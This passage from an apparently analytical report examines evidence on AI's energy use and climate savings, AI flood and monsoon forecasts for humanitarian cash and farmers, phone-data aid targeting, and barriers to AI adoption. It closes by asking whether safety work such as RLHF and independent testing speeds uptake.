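The opposing view is that AI has already increased energy demand, while most of the savings have yet to appear. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts the 50 per cent growth of AI data centres in 2025 with slow and patchy use of AI by energy companies. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, largely on data centres, while an article in RiEnergia notes that only 2 per cent of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to firms focused on AI. Some developers can't get a grid connection soon enough and plan to burn gas on site, and such plants may total 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. The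 news site illuminem warned that AI's climate promise could remain an "overhyped offset", meaning a promised cut elsewhere that is used to excuse emissions now.

The sceptics have the better evidence for the next few years, because meters record the added electricity use, whereas the large savings have only been modelled. AI is still not a major cause of climate change, since 350 million tonnes is about 1 per cent of current global emissions from burning fuel. The evidence doesn't show whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall in the longer term.

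Most of the savings don't need the data centres, although both sides tend to assume they do. The software that runs a building's heating or forecasts a wind farm's output is usually a small, specialised model, and many commercial products still use older kinds of machine learning. Training a specialised scientific model typically takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train a leading language model. A government could therefore promote AI in factories and power grids without accepting every new data centre, and approving them wouldn't guarantee any savings. The savings and the data centres are still partly connected, because methods developed for large language models now also help predict the properties of new materials, and grid operators have begun to use language models to search their records.

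## Can AI make humanitarian aid earlier and better aimed?

Humanitarian aid is the cash, food, shelter and medical care that governments, charities and the United Nations (UN) give people in disasters and wars. It often arrives late. When Bangladesh flooded in 2019, cash from a UN emergency fund reached families about 100 days after the water peaked. Weather forecasts like those that help grid operators plan for wind can also help aid agencies prepare for floods. AI might help agencies act sooner and find the people who most need help.

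Trials have found modest benefits from earlier cash and better forecasts. Nearly all of the trials used forecasts made without modern AI, so they are stronger evidence for early warning in general than for AI.

### Forecasting a flood

A conventional flood model uses equations to simulate how rain runs off the land and down a river. Engineers tune it with measurements from river gauges, which many rivers in poor countries lack. Google's system is a neural network that learns from thousands of rivers how weather and terrain affect the flow, so it can make forecasts for rivers without gauges. It also takes past weather into account, because soil still wet from last month's rain can't absorb much more. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* describes a version trained on close to 16,000 gauges, up from 5,680, with an AI weather forecast as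 one of its inputs.

Google's newest flood model improves most on the previous version where rivers have gauges. In tests on 1,223 river basins, its forecasts six days ahead were about as reliable as the previous version's same-day forecasts. In basins without gauges, it gained only one day of lead time. *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether Google's system is ready for real operations. An aid agency has to know whether particular villages will flood in a particular week, and a model that does well on average over a thousand basins may still get that wrong.

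### Paying people before the flood

In anticipatory action, an agency decides in advance who will get help, where the money will come from and which forecast will release it. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, tried this on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in July 2020. When forecasters saw a better than 50 per cent chance of a flow that the river reaches about once in five years, staff started phoning families to check their details. A week later, the five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which released the money. WFP sent the first payments three days later.

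In *Fast Action for Floods* (2025), Christian, Dunsch and colleagues tested whether the timing of aid matters. They randomly divided 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh into groups that received the same flood warning and, within each country, the same sum: about $115 per household in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. One group got the money within days of the flood's peak, and the main comparison group got it a month or more later. A few weeks after the flood, when only the first group had its money, those families scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of how well they ate and had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression.

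As expected, people who received cash early did better than those still waiting for it. Once both groups had their money, they did equally well, so the early group had gained some weeks of better food and less distress without falling behind afterwards. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* reports slightly different results from a randomised trial in conflict-affected northeast Nigeria. Families who received cash early took more precautions and invested more than families paid after the flood, but did not spend significantly more on food or anything else.

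Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *The Importance of Being Early?*, a study of the 2020 programme in Bangladesh. Three months after the payment, recipients rated their satisfaction with life 18.7 per cent higher than similar families who got nothing. They had also been more likely to move relatives and animals away from the flood. However, the study compared early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing. It also wasn't randomised. The comparison families were on the same aid lists but lacked a working account with bKash, the only mobile payment company WFP had hired.

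That choice of company left out many people. WFP aimed to help 40,000 households but paid 23,434. Almost all of the families surveyed had some kind of digital wallet, so hiring several companies might have helped more than a better forecast would have.

None of these studies shows what AI adds. Christian and colleagues used triggers from national forecasters and the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European service based mainly on conventional simulation. They also chose recipients before the floods, and the floods came, so the trial didn't measure the cost of false alarms.

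GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, acted on a false alarm from Google's forecasts when Cyclone Freddy hit Mozambique in 2023. It sent $225 each, about $940,000 in total, to 4,183 people in 11 villages where the forecasts showed rivers rising to dangerous levels. Severe floods never reached those villages. Poor families can use the money even without a flood, but it did not go to people hit by severe flooding.

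An agency can avoid false alarms by waiting until it knows where the flood is, but then the cash comes late. Let B be the extra good that a dollar does by arriving before a flood instead of after it, and C the good lost when the dollar goes to a village that stays dry. If p is the probability of a flood, paying early is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If B and C are equal, a 50 per cent chance of flooding is enough. But if early cash is only slightly better than late cash, as the trials suggest, C may be three times B, and the agency should wait until the forecast chance of flooding is at least 75 per cent. Better forecasts are valuable because they reach that threshold while there is still time to act.

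GiveDirectly tried again in 2024 in Kogi, a state in Nigeria. The trigger for payments was a forecast that a fifth of a community's land would flood, and staff checked the forecasts against residents' daily reports of the water level. The residents caught some early flooding that the AI alone might have missed. All 53 communities that the charity had chosen flooded. According to the summary in GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), more than 4,600 people got $105 before the flood peaked. But by the charity's own dates, 3,250 people got the money before the peak, and another 1,400 got it three days after the peak because staff had paused payments to check identities.

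GiveDirectly also reports that weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share of recipients short of food fell from 97 to 7 per cent. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group. Recipients got a second payment of $210, and some recovery would be normal once the water had gone and people could work again. The forecasts were good enough to pay most people in time, but these figures don't show how much the early payment helped.

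### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers who depend on rain have to guess when the monsoon will start. If they sow after a false start, the seedlings may die in the next dry spell, but if they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season.

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon, farmers in another 100 received nothing, and those in the remaining 50 were offered insurance. The forecast was for an average year, which was good news for farmers who had expected late rain and bad news for those who had expected early rain. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, farmers who received good news planted 21 per cent more land than similar farmers without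 the forecast, and those who received bad news planted 22 per cent less.

These changes seem to have made people better off. Food consumption per person was 7 per cent higher in the forecast villages. An overall welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain that was barely statistically significant. Floods in July made profits hard to interpret. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits fell by about $341 for those who had expected early rain and rose by about $493 for those who had expected late rain, but both estimates are imprecise.

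The World Bank's main report for 2026 presents Telangana as a success for AI. According to *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026), the report credits an AI forecasting system with saving farmers as much as $560, which is the top of a range, not an average. The AI label is also doubtful, because the forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, which used a 2016 method that predicts the start of the monsoon from temperature and humidity in two regions. The trial is good evidence that farmers benefit from accurate forecasts, whether or not they come from AI.

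Modern AI came into use in 2025, when India's agriculture ministry texted weekly AI forecasts of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues had first compared six AI models with the monsoon's historical average dates (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026). In the central monsoon region, most of the models were about two days more accurate than those averages up to 15 days ahead, but had little or no advantage beyond that. They were also overconfident.

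A historical average is too easy to beat, because farmers can see whether it has rained. For one region, past records give a 9 per cent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who is still waiting on that date can rule out all the years in which it came earlier:

$$P(\text{starts next week, given no start yet}) = \frac{P(\text{starts next week})}{P(\text{no start yet})} = \frac{0.09}{0.214} \approx 0.42$$

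The 0.214 means that in about one year in five, the monsoon has still not arrived on 26 June. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, decided not to send farmers anything less accurate than this updated estimate. More than a week ahead, the AI models alone were less accurate. A blend of two AI models with the updated estimate was more accurate than the estimate alone for up to four weeks ahead in tests on the years 2000 to 2024.

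The blend did well in 2025, when the monsoon arrived early in the south and then stalled for more than two weeks. But in seven of the 28 areas that received the messages, the rains had begun before the first forecast went out.

Nobody has published a trial of the 2025 messages. In phone surveys in two states, 31 to 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many would have changed their plans anyway. Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who worked on the programme, projects that farmers will gain more than $100 for every dollar spent (University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*).

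Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than profits. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy hardy seed that yields less in a normal year. If the rain comes, profits fall, although the farmer was right to be careful. The argument is sound as long as farmers understand the forecast. A farmer who misread a 30 per cent chance as a certainty would also change plans, and a survey would record that as a success.

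Governments have still moved quickly. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Telangana now sends AI forecasts by WhatsApp, with voice notes for people who can't read (Evidence Action, *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*).

### Finding the poorest people in Togo

When COVID-19 closed much of Togo's economy in 2020, the government wanted to send money to the poorest people but had no register of who they were. When its cash programme, Novissi, expanded to rural areas, it chose recipients in two steps. First, a model trained on household surveys estimated from satellite images which areas were poorest. Researchers then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards, and trained a second model to recognise patterns in the phone records of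 the poorest, such as how often they made calls. This model could then estimate the poverty of every other subscriber in the chosen areas, and the programme sent money by phone to those the model ranked poorest.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, found that Novissi's method wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the government's other options, which were to pay people based on where they lived. It left out 9 to 35 per cent more than methods based on a full register of households would have.

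Suppose a country has 100,000 poor families and choosing recipients by area misses 50,000 of them. The phone method would reach 2,000 to 10,500 more. If the phone method missed 45,000, a full register would miss only about 33,000 to 41,000. So the phone method is a good substitute when there is no register and no time to build one, but it is still worth building one before the next crisis.

Later studies found that phone data could help to choose who should receive aid, but not to check whether the aid had helped them. In Afghanistan, Aiken and other colleagues found that phone data identified the very poorest households nearly as well as surveys of what people owned and consumed, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. In Togo, they randomised some of the Novissi payments. Surveys showed that recipients ate better and had better mental health, but poverty estimates based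 on their phone records did not reflect these improvements.

About 15 per cent of households in Togo had no mobile phone, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, so the phone method could not reach them. Among people with phones, the method did not disadvantage women or any ethnic, religious or age group. In Kogi, GiveDirectly asked people to enrol by phone but also sent staff to look for 3,000 people who hadn't answered its calls. GiveDirectly has elsewhere advertised remote targeting as a way to get cash to the neediest communities "in minutes", but after Kogi it described such methods as a supplement to field teams.

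It is difficult to appeal when a model selects who gets aid. A family can complain that a register wrongly lists a cow they have sold, but they can't easily dispute a score based on hundreds of patterns in their phone use. Of the 38,000 people who enrolled in Kogi, more than 33,000 got nothing, mostly because they lived outside the chosen area or could not show that they lived inside it. GiveDirectly admits that leaving people out without an explanation makes people trust it less, and says it is still working on this.

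Phone records also show where people sleep and whom they call, which an army or militia could use to find them. Aid agencies have already lost control of less revealing data. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discovered that hackers had broken into its records on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war or disaster. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that the UN's refugee agency had collected details of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh's government had then passed those details to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled. Nearly all the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them this would happen. The UN agency replied that its staff had asked every family for permission.

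Both accounts could be partly true, because someone who needs food may agree to anything on the form. The ICRC accepts in its data protection handbook that consent is often not valid in an emergency. It tells staff to rely on another legal ground, such as protecting a person's life, and still to explain what they will do with the data. This is more honest than collecting signatures from people who didn't feel free to refuse, but it leaves the agency to judge whether the risk is worth taking. The simplest protection is to collect less data and delete it sooner, but that leaves less for a model to use.

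### Chatbots and casework

Refugees need to know where to register, which documents to bring and whether a clinic will treat them. A chatbot could answer at any hour and in many languages, but few published evaluations give accuracy figures. The trials of language models in African clinics tested advice to health workers, who could reject it, whereas a refugee who is told the wrong deadline may have no way to notice. Refugees might also leave out facts that the chatbot needs, as people often did in Bean's British trial.

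Some of the clearest figures come from the UK Home Office's 2025 evaluation of two AI tools for asylum caseworkers. One searched official guidance on conditions in other countries and saved about 37 minutes per case. The other summarised asylum interviews and saved about 23 minutes, but 9 per cent of its summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and staff removed those summaries from the trial. The time savings don't show whether the right people get protection, which is the outcome that matters. An error in a summary can look like a contradiction in the applicant's story, and caseworkers who check every line against the transcript lose much of the time they saved.

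Machine translation has a similar weakness. It works best in languages with a lot of written text to train on, but many refugees speak languages with little, such as Rohingya, which few of its speakers write. An agency could reasonably use machine translation for a message about opening hours, where a mistake is a nuisance, but still pay an interpreter for an asylum claim, because a wrong date or pronoun can make someone lose their case.

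### When the money runs out

Better information helps only if somebody can act on it. In January 2026, floods in southern Africa killed 200 to 300 people even though weather agencies had issued warnings. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026), which describes a new AI forecasting system for the region, attributes the deaths to people not receiving, understanding or acting on the warnings. In Sudan, experts confirmed famine in the Zamzam camp in August 2024, but fighting and the siege of the nearby city of El Fasher kept most food out.

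Aid money has also become much scarcer. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and several European governments cut their aid budgets. The UN's humanitarian appeals raised about $12 billion that year, roughly a quarter of the amount requested. For 2026, the UN prioritized 87 million of the nearly 240 million people it judged to be in need. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected that the American cuts could cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030, assuming the cuts last and nobody replaces the money.

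Careful targeting matters more when there is less to give, but it can't make up for losses of this size. In the invented example, choosing by area reached 50,000 poor families, and the phone method at its best reached 60,500. If the budget fell by a quarter and the number reached fell in proportion, the phone method would reach about 45,400, fewer than choosing by area reached with the full budget.

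The cuts have also disrupted the collection of data that AI relies on. USAID paid for the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which went offline for months in 2025, and for the Demographic and Health Surveys, a major source of data on living standards in poor countries. Researchers use household surveys like these to train satellite models of poverty. Without new surveys, the models can still produce estimates, but nobody will be able to check those estimates properly.

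The funding cuts are less of a threat to monsoon forecasts than to flood payments. A text message costs very little, and a farmer who gets one can change the sowing date without waiting for an agency. A flood forecast can trigger payments only while an agency has money to send. The families in Nepal got $115 each, but without funds the agency could have given them only a warning.

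## What keeps working AI tools from being used?

An accurate flood forecast does little good if an aid agency has no money to act on it. Other AI tools also work but go unused. The claim that safety work speeds up adoption assumes that distrust is a large part of the reason. Wilson (2024) argued in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that organisations won't use AI they can't trust, so safety testing could encourage them to adopt it. As evidence, Wilson noted that only 5 per cent of American businesses used AI and only 39 per cent of Americans would trust it at work.

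Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Part of the rise to that figure comes from a broader survey question, but use did grow, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that trust remained low. Low use and low trust together don't show that distrust keeps firms from using AI, and firms without it mostly say that they have no use for it or nobody who can run it. Doubts about safety probably matter most in places such as hospitals and power grids, where somebody is held responsible for a failure.

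### The reasons firms give

The main barrier depends on how close a firm is to using AI. North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI most often say it is "not applicable" to their work, followed by not knowing what it can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. In the euro area, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and investing in AI*, found that 30 per cent of firms that don't use AI see no use for it, while about 20 per cent cite incompatible systems or a shortage of skills. When European Central Bank researchers counted non-users together with firms that use AI a little, which have evidently found some use for it, a shortage of skills came first, followed by concerns about data privacy, ethics and compatibility (Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*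 (2026)).

AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports 2025 data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, on why some firms considered AI but don't use it. About 70 per cent of these firms lacked expertise, 54 per cent found the legal consequences unclear, 53 per cent worried about breaching data protection and 18 per cent thought AI would not be useful. But these firms make up only 11 per cent of all firms with ten or more staff. Another 20 per cent use AI. The remaining 69 per cent or so have never considered it, so they are unlikely to be waiting for better safety tests.

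The same figures give a rough upper limit on how many firms reassurance alone could persuade to use AI. If 70 per cent of the firms that considered AI lack the expertise to use it, removing every legal, ethical and privacy worry could change the decision of at most the other 30 per cent, or about 3 in every 100 firms overall (0.30 × 11 = 3.3). This calculation assumes that firms' answers are accurate, and it leaves out firms that already use AI and might use it more.

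Among large firms, more than half of which already use AI, Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, gives the full list of reasons:

| Reason for not using AI | Share of all large EU firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.3% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 8.1% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.0% |
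| Cost | 5.5% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.4% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 1.6% |

None of these reasons is simply that AI makes too many mistakes, so firms worried about mistakes had to give another reason. A manager who says the firm lacks expertise may mean that nobody there can judge whether the software is reliable, in which case a trustworthy certificate could partly replace the missing expert. Some firms that cite legal doubt may fear a lawsuit if AI harms a customer, while others may be unsure what the EU's AI Act requires of them. More safety rules could add to that uncertainty, and the EU was still changing the Act's timetable in July 2026.

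The euro area survey listed distrust of AI's output as a reason for not using AI, and firms less than five years old chose it more often than established ones. Yet young firms are also the heaviest users, with 56 per cent making moderate or significant use of AI, compared with 38 per cent of all firms. Distrust and high adoption can evidently exist in the same group of firms, though the young firms that avoid AI may be unusual.

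### Hospitals

Approval, payment and liability matter more in hospitals than in most businesses, so general surveys of firms are little help in understanding them. By 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Hospitals still need a way to pay for them, and American hospitals earn much of their income by billing insurers for listed services. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor's interpretation, in 2018, but the system didn't get its own billing code until 2021.

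A doctor may face a lawsuit for following bad advice from AI or for overriding good advice. The company behind IDx-DR dealt with this by accepting liability for the system's diagnoses. These examples show how payment and liability can delay the use of a working tool, but not how many hospitals they stop from using one.

Usefulness and fit matter too. Stanford's polyp-detection software did not find more adenomas, and Penda needed coaches to get its clinicians to act on warnings. A safety certificate would not have solved either problem. The Swedish regions that adopted AI for breast screening had a trial to reassure them, but they also had a shortage of radiologists that the software could ease.

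### Energy companies

Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their largest barrier to using AI. Scattered data and concerns about data protection, privacy and cybersecurity also held them back. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10 per cent of the world's consumption, and much old equipment can't send data to a computer. The concern about cybersecurity is partly about safety, because software that can control a power grid gives attackers a new way to attack it.

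Payment rules can also discourage the use of AI tools. Many regulators let grid companies earn a return on what they build, so a company may profit more from a new power line than from sensors and software that make the line unnecessary. Better safety testing would not change that incentive.

Grid operators seem more cautious about using AI where a mistake would be worse. In the IEA's earlier survey, far fewer used it to run the grid in real time, where an error could cause a blackout, than to plan maintenance. Doubts about reliability could explain the difference, but so could old control systems and a shortage of live data.

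### Research laboratories

Scientists can try most AI tools without asking a regulator, but few published papers depend on them. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) collected 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. They used a language model to classify the sentences around each citation by whether the scientists had used the foundation model, customised it or only mentioned it, and they corrected for the language model's mistakes.

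The share of scientific papers that used or customised a foundation model rose from 0.06 per cent in 2016 to 1.5 per cent in 2024. By comparison, about 36 per cent of biomedical studies use microscopes. In 2024 the share was 38 per cent in linguistics and 19 per cent in computer science, but only 4.3 per cent in engineering, which ranked third. Scientists also chose old and small models. The average model they used was 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry and 6 years old in physics. The average new model in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average one scientists used.

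Trišović and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty keep scientists from using larger models. That is plausible, since 78 per cent of the models scientists used were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. But the researchers inferred this from papers rather than asking scientists. Scientists could also be choosing older, open-weight models for reliability, because other people have had years to find an old model's faults and anyone can download an open-weight model to repeat a result. After the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, scientists may also worry that an AI company could learn from their unpublished ideas.

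The study's figure of 1.5 per cent covers only uses of AI that scientists reported in print and might have to defend to reviewers. Surveys show that other scientists often use language models for everyday tasks, most of which never appear in a paper's list of methods.

### Why people use what they say they distrust

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, although surveys keep finding widespread distrust of AI. In the largest international survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent used AI regularly, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. At least 20 per cent therefore used AI regularly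 without being willing to trust it.

American polls show use of AI growing despite the public's doubts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. A few weeks earlier, an AP-NORC (2026) poll found that 52 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good over the next decade, while 14 per cent expected the reverse. Yet daily use of chatbots had risen from 6 to 11 per cent in two years. Those daily users could all be among the 14 per cent of optimists, so this poll alone doesn't show that people who fear AI are using it. The international survey is better evidence because its percentages are high enough that the two groups must overlap.

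One reason for the mismatch is that pollsters often ask about AI's effect on society, whereas people usually open a chatbot for help with a task of their own, such as writing a letter. Someone may worry that AI will cause unemployment and still use it, since refusing would do almost nothing to protect anyone's job. People can also use AI without trusting it by checking its answers or asking only about things that don't matter much. In the AP-NORC poll, 49 per cent had little or no confidence that AI's information was reliable, but 46 per cent thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand.

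But people don't always take that care. In the Melbourne study, 66 per cent said they relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that a tool is safe, and people may still use a tool they say they distrust.

Distrust may still keep some people from using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025, and it might have fallen faster if they had trusted AI more. People who distrust AI can also slow it down as voters and neighbours. Labow reports that about eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the IEA notes growing local opposition to data centres.

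### Trying a tool and answering for it

A consumer can try a chatbot for a few minutes, ignore a bad answer and quit the next day. An institution usually has to buy the tool, connect it to other systems and train its staff. If the tool fails, it may harm a patient or customer who never chose to use it, and a doctor, manager or grid operator is responsible for that harm.

Suppose an AI tool saves an amount s on each case, and a serious error that staff would not have made costs the institution L. Leaving aside other costs, the tool is worth using if the probability p of such an error satisfies

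$$p < \frac{s}{L}$$

If software saves a hospital $10 per scan and a serious error costs it $100,000, the rate of serious errors must be below 1 in 10,000 for the software to save money overall. The hospital can't establish this in a week's trial, because it would need about 30,000 scans without a serious error to be 95 per cent confident. Someone using a chatbot to write an email needs only a few attempts to judge it, because most errors are easy to see and do little harm.

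This may help explain why so many firms have tried AI but so few rely on it. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that roughly 70 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia have adopted AI, far above the US Census Bureau's figure of 18 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that such estimates vary with the wording of the question. Broad questions count firms that are only experimenting. In the euro area, 33 per cent of firms use AI very rarely or as an experiment. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a survey of small and medium-sized companies where 42 per cent used AI or other software to help manage work, but only 2 per cent fully automated decisions. The article names high costs and skill shortages as the barriers to wider use, so caution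 is at most part of the reason.

Employees who use AI on their own initiative fall between consumers and institutions. About 23 per cent of American businesses report that staff use AI for work, compared with 18 per cent that use it in a business function. Bonney and colleagues find that workers can use AI even where the firm has not adopted it. The employee saves time, but the firm may suffer the consequences of a mistake, so the employee has less reason to worry about safety.

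Bad medical advice from a chatbot can be as harmful at home as in a clinic, but consumers can underestimate the danger and keep using the chatbot because they don't recognise its errors. Doubts about safety therefore affect consumers less than the risks would justify. Those doubts are most likely to determine whether a tool gets used in an institution that already has the skills, data and money to use it, and wants it for decisions that are hard to reverse. A clinic without electronic records would need to set them up first, however safe the software was.

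## How could early safety work speed up adoption?

Safety work might persuade a hesitant hospital to use an AI tool by making the tool more useful, proving its quality, preventing accidents elsewhere that would discredit all such tools, or helping to settle who pays for harm. Each of these works only under certain conditions.

### Who makes the claim

Aguirre, who called distrust the main barrier to adoption, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that companies cause this distrust by building one system to do everything instead of tools for specific purposes. He proposed a process similar to drug approval, in which a developer would state what a product does and show an outside authority that it does so safely and reliably before selling it.

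A year earlier, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre opposed building superintelligence and recommended controllable "tool AI" instead. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he accepted that cures for disease would then take longer and called this "a real cost". This is compatible with his later position, because a ban could delay the most powerful systems while testing sped up the use of weaker ones.

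*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei wrote with five colleagues, predicted that researchers who learned to anticipate accidents would be better at building useful AI. In February 2020 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside shortages of investment and skills. It expected clear rules to speed up uptake. By 2026 the British government was applying the argument about trust to alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its announcement of a £27 million research fund, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that alignment research tackles the trust barrier "head-on".

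The Commission's version fits the surveys of firms better than Aguirre's does, because distrust was only one barrier among several.

Safety work might also speed up adoption in poorer countries by building trust. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, partly to security that reassured its users. But they also write that people in these countries already trust AI. If so, more trust would do little for adoption there, and safety work would have to help in some other way. They suggest it could also attract foreign investors.

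### Tools that do what people ask

Safety work that prevents mistakes also improves the product, because a system that rarely fails can take on longer jobs. If an AI agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 20-step job only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 82 per cent of such jobs.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. In RLHF, people repeatedly pick the better of two answers from the model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

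Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020 because he thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people judging its behaviour (Christiano, 2023, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*). The work turned out to be commercially useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out later that year.

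Safety work makes a tool more useful only if it fixes failures that ordinary users run into, such as a model ignoring their instructions. A model that would help one user in a million make a weapon is far more dangerous, but the other users would not notice if developers fixed it.

Some safety researchers think RLHF did harm because it was so useful. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to the method and argued that it removed an obstacle to selling language models. According to another comment there, RLHF also gave developers finer control over chatbots, including a way to prevent the controversial remarks that had been the biggest problem with earlier ones. ChatGPT then set off a race between companies to build more powerful systems. The critic may give RLHF too much credit, since ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and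 based on a better model than the GPT-3 of 2020.

Christiano found such objections unpersuasive, partly because he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time. But that defence weakens RLHF as evidence that safety speeds up adoption, because a method that hardly affected sales can't have done much for adoption either. If RLHF did make ChatGPT a success, it probably sped up the race as well.

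*A note about differential technological development* argues that research which advances both safety and capabilities usually does more harm than good, even if it advances safety more than capabilities, because some safety research must be done in sequence. Suppose that making a dangerous kind of AI safe takes ten years of successive steps, and that this AI is eleven years away. A discovery that brings the AI two years closer leaves too little time, unless the discovery also shortens the safety research by at least a year. The argument matters most to people who expect such an AI, and it has little force against making a polyp detector more reliable.

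### What a test is worth to a buyer

Safety work can also help buyers tell good tools from bad ones. The theory comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which imagines used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars drop out too, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold at any price.

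AI tools can create a similar problem. Imagine 100 tools that look alike. Half are good and worth +10 each to a buyer, and half are bad and worth −14, because their errors cost more than they save. The average is −2, so sensible buyers want none of them. Now an independent laboratory introduces a test that passes 90 per cent of the good tools and 10 per cent of the bad ones. That means 45 good tools and 5 bad ones pass, and their average value is

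$$\frac{45 \times 10 - 5 \times 14}{50} = 7.6$$

Buyers take all 50. The result is different if a bad tool costs its buyer only 4:

| | Bad tools worth −14 | Bad tools worth −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value without a test | −2 | +3 |
| Tools bought without a test | None | All |
| Average value of tools that pass | +7.6 | +8.6 |
| Tools bought with a test | Half | Half |
| Total value per tool offered, without a test | 0 | 3 |
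| Total value per tool offered, with a test | 3.8 | 4.3 |

In the second case, people were already buying everything, so the test halves adoption. It still helps buyers avoid most of the bad tools. A test therefore increases adoption only where doubts about quality are keeping buyers away.

The test that gets the most tools adopted isn't necessarily the best either. If a laxer laboratory passed 60 per cent of the bad tools in the first case, 75 tools would pass, with an average value of 0.4. Buyers would take more tools than under the strict test, but the total value would fall from 380 to 30.

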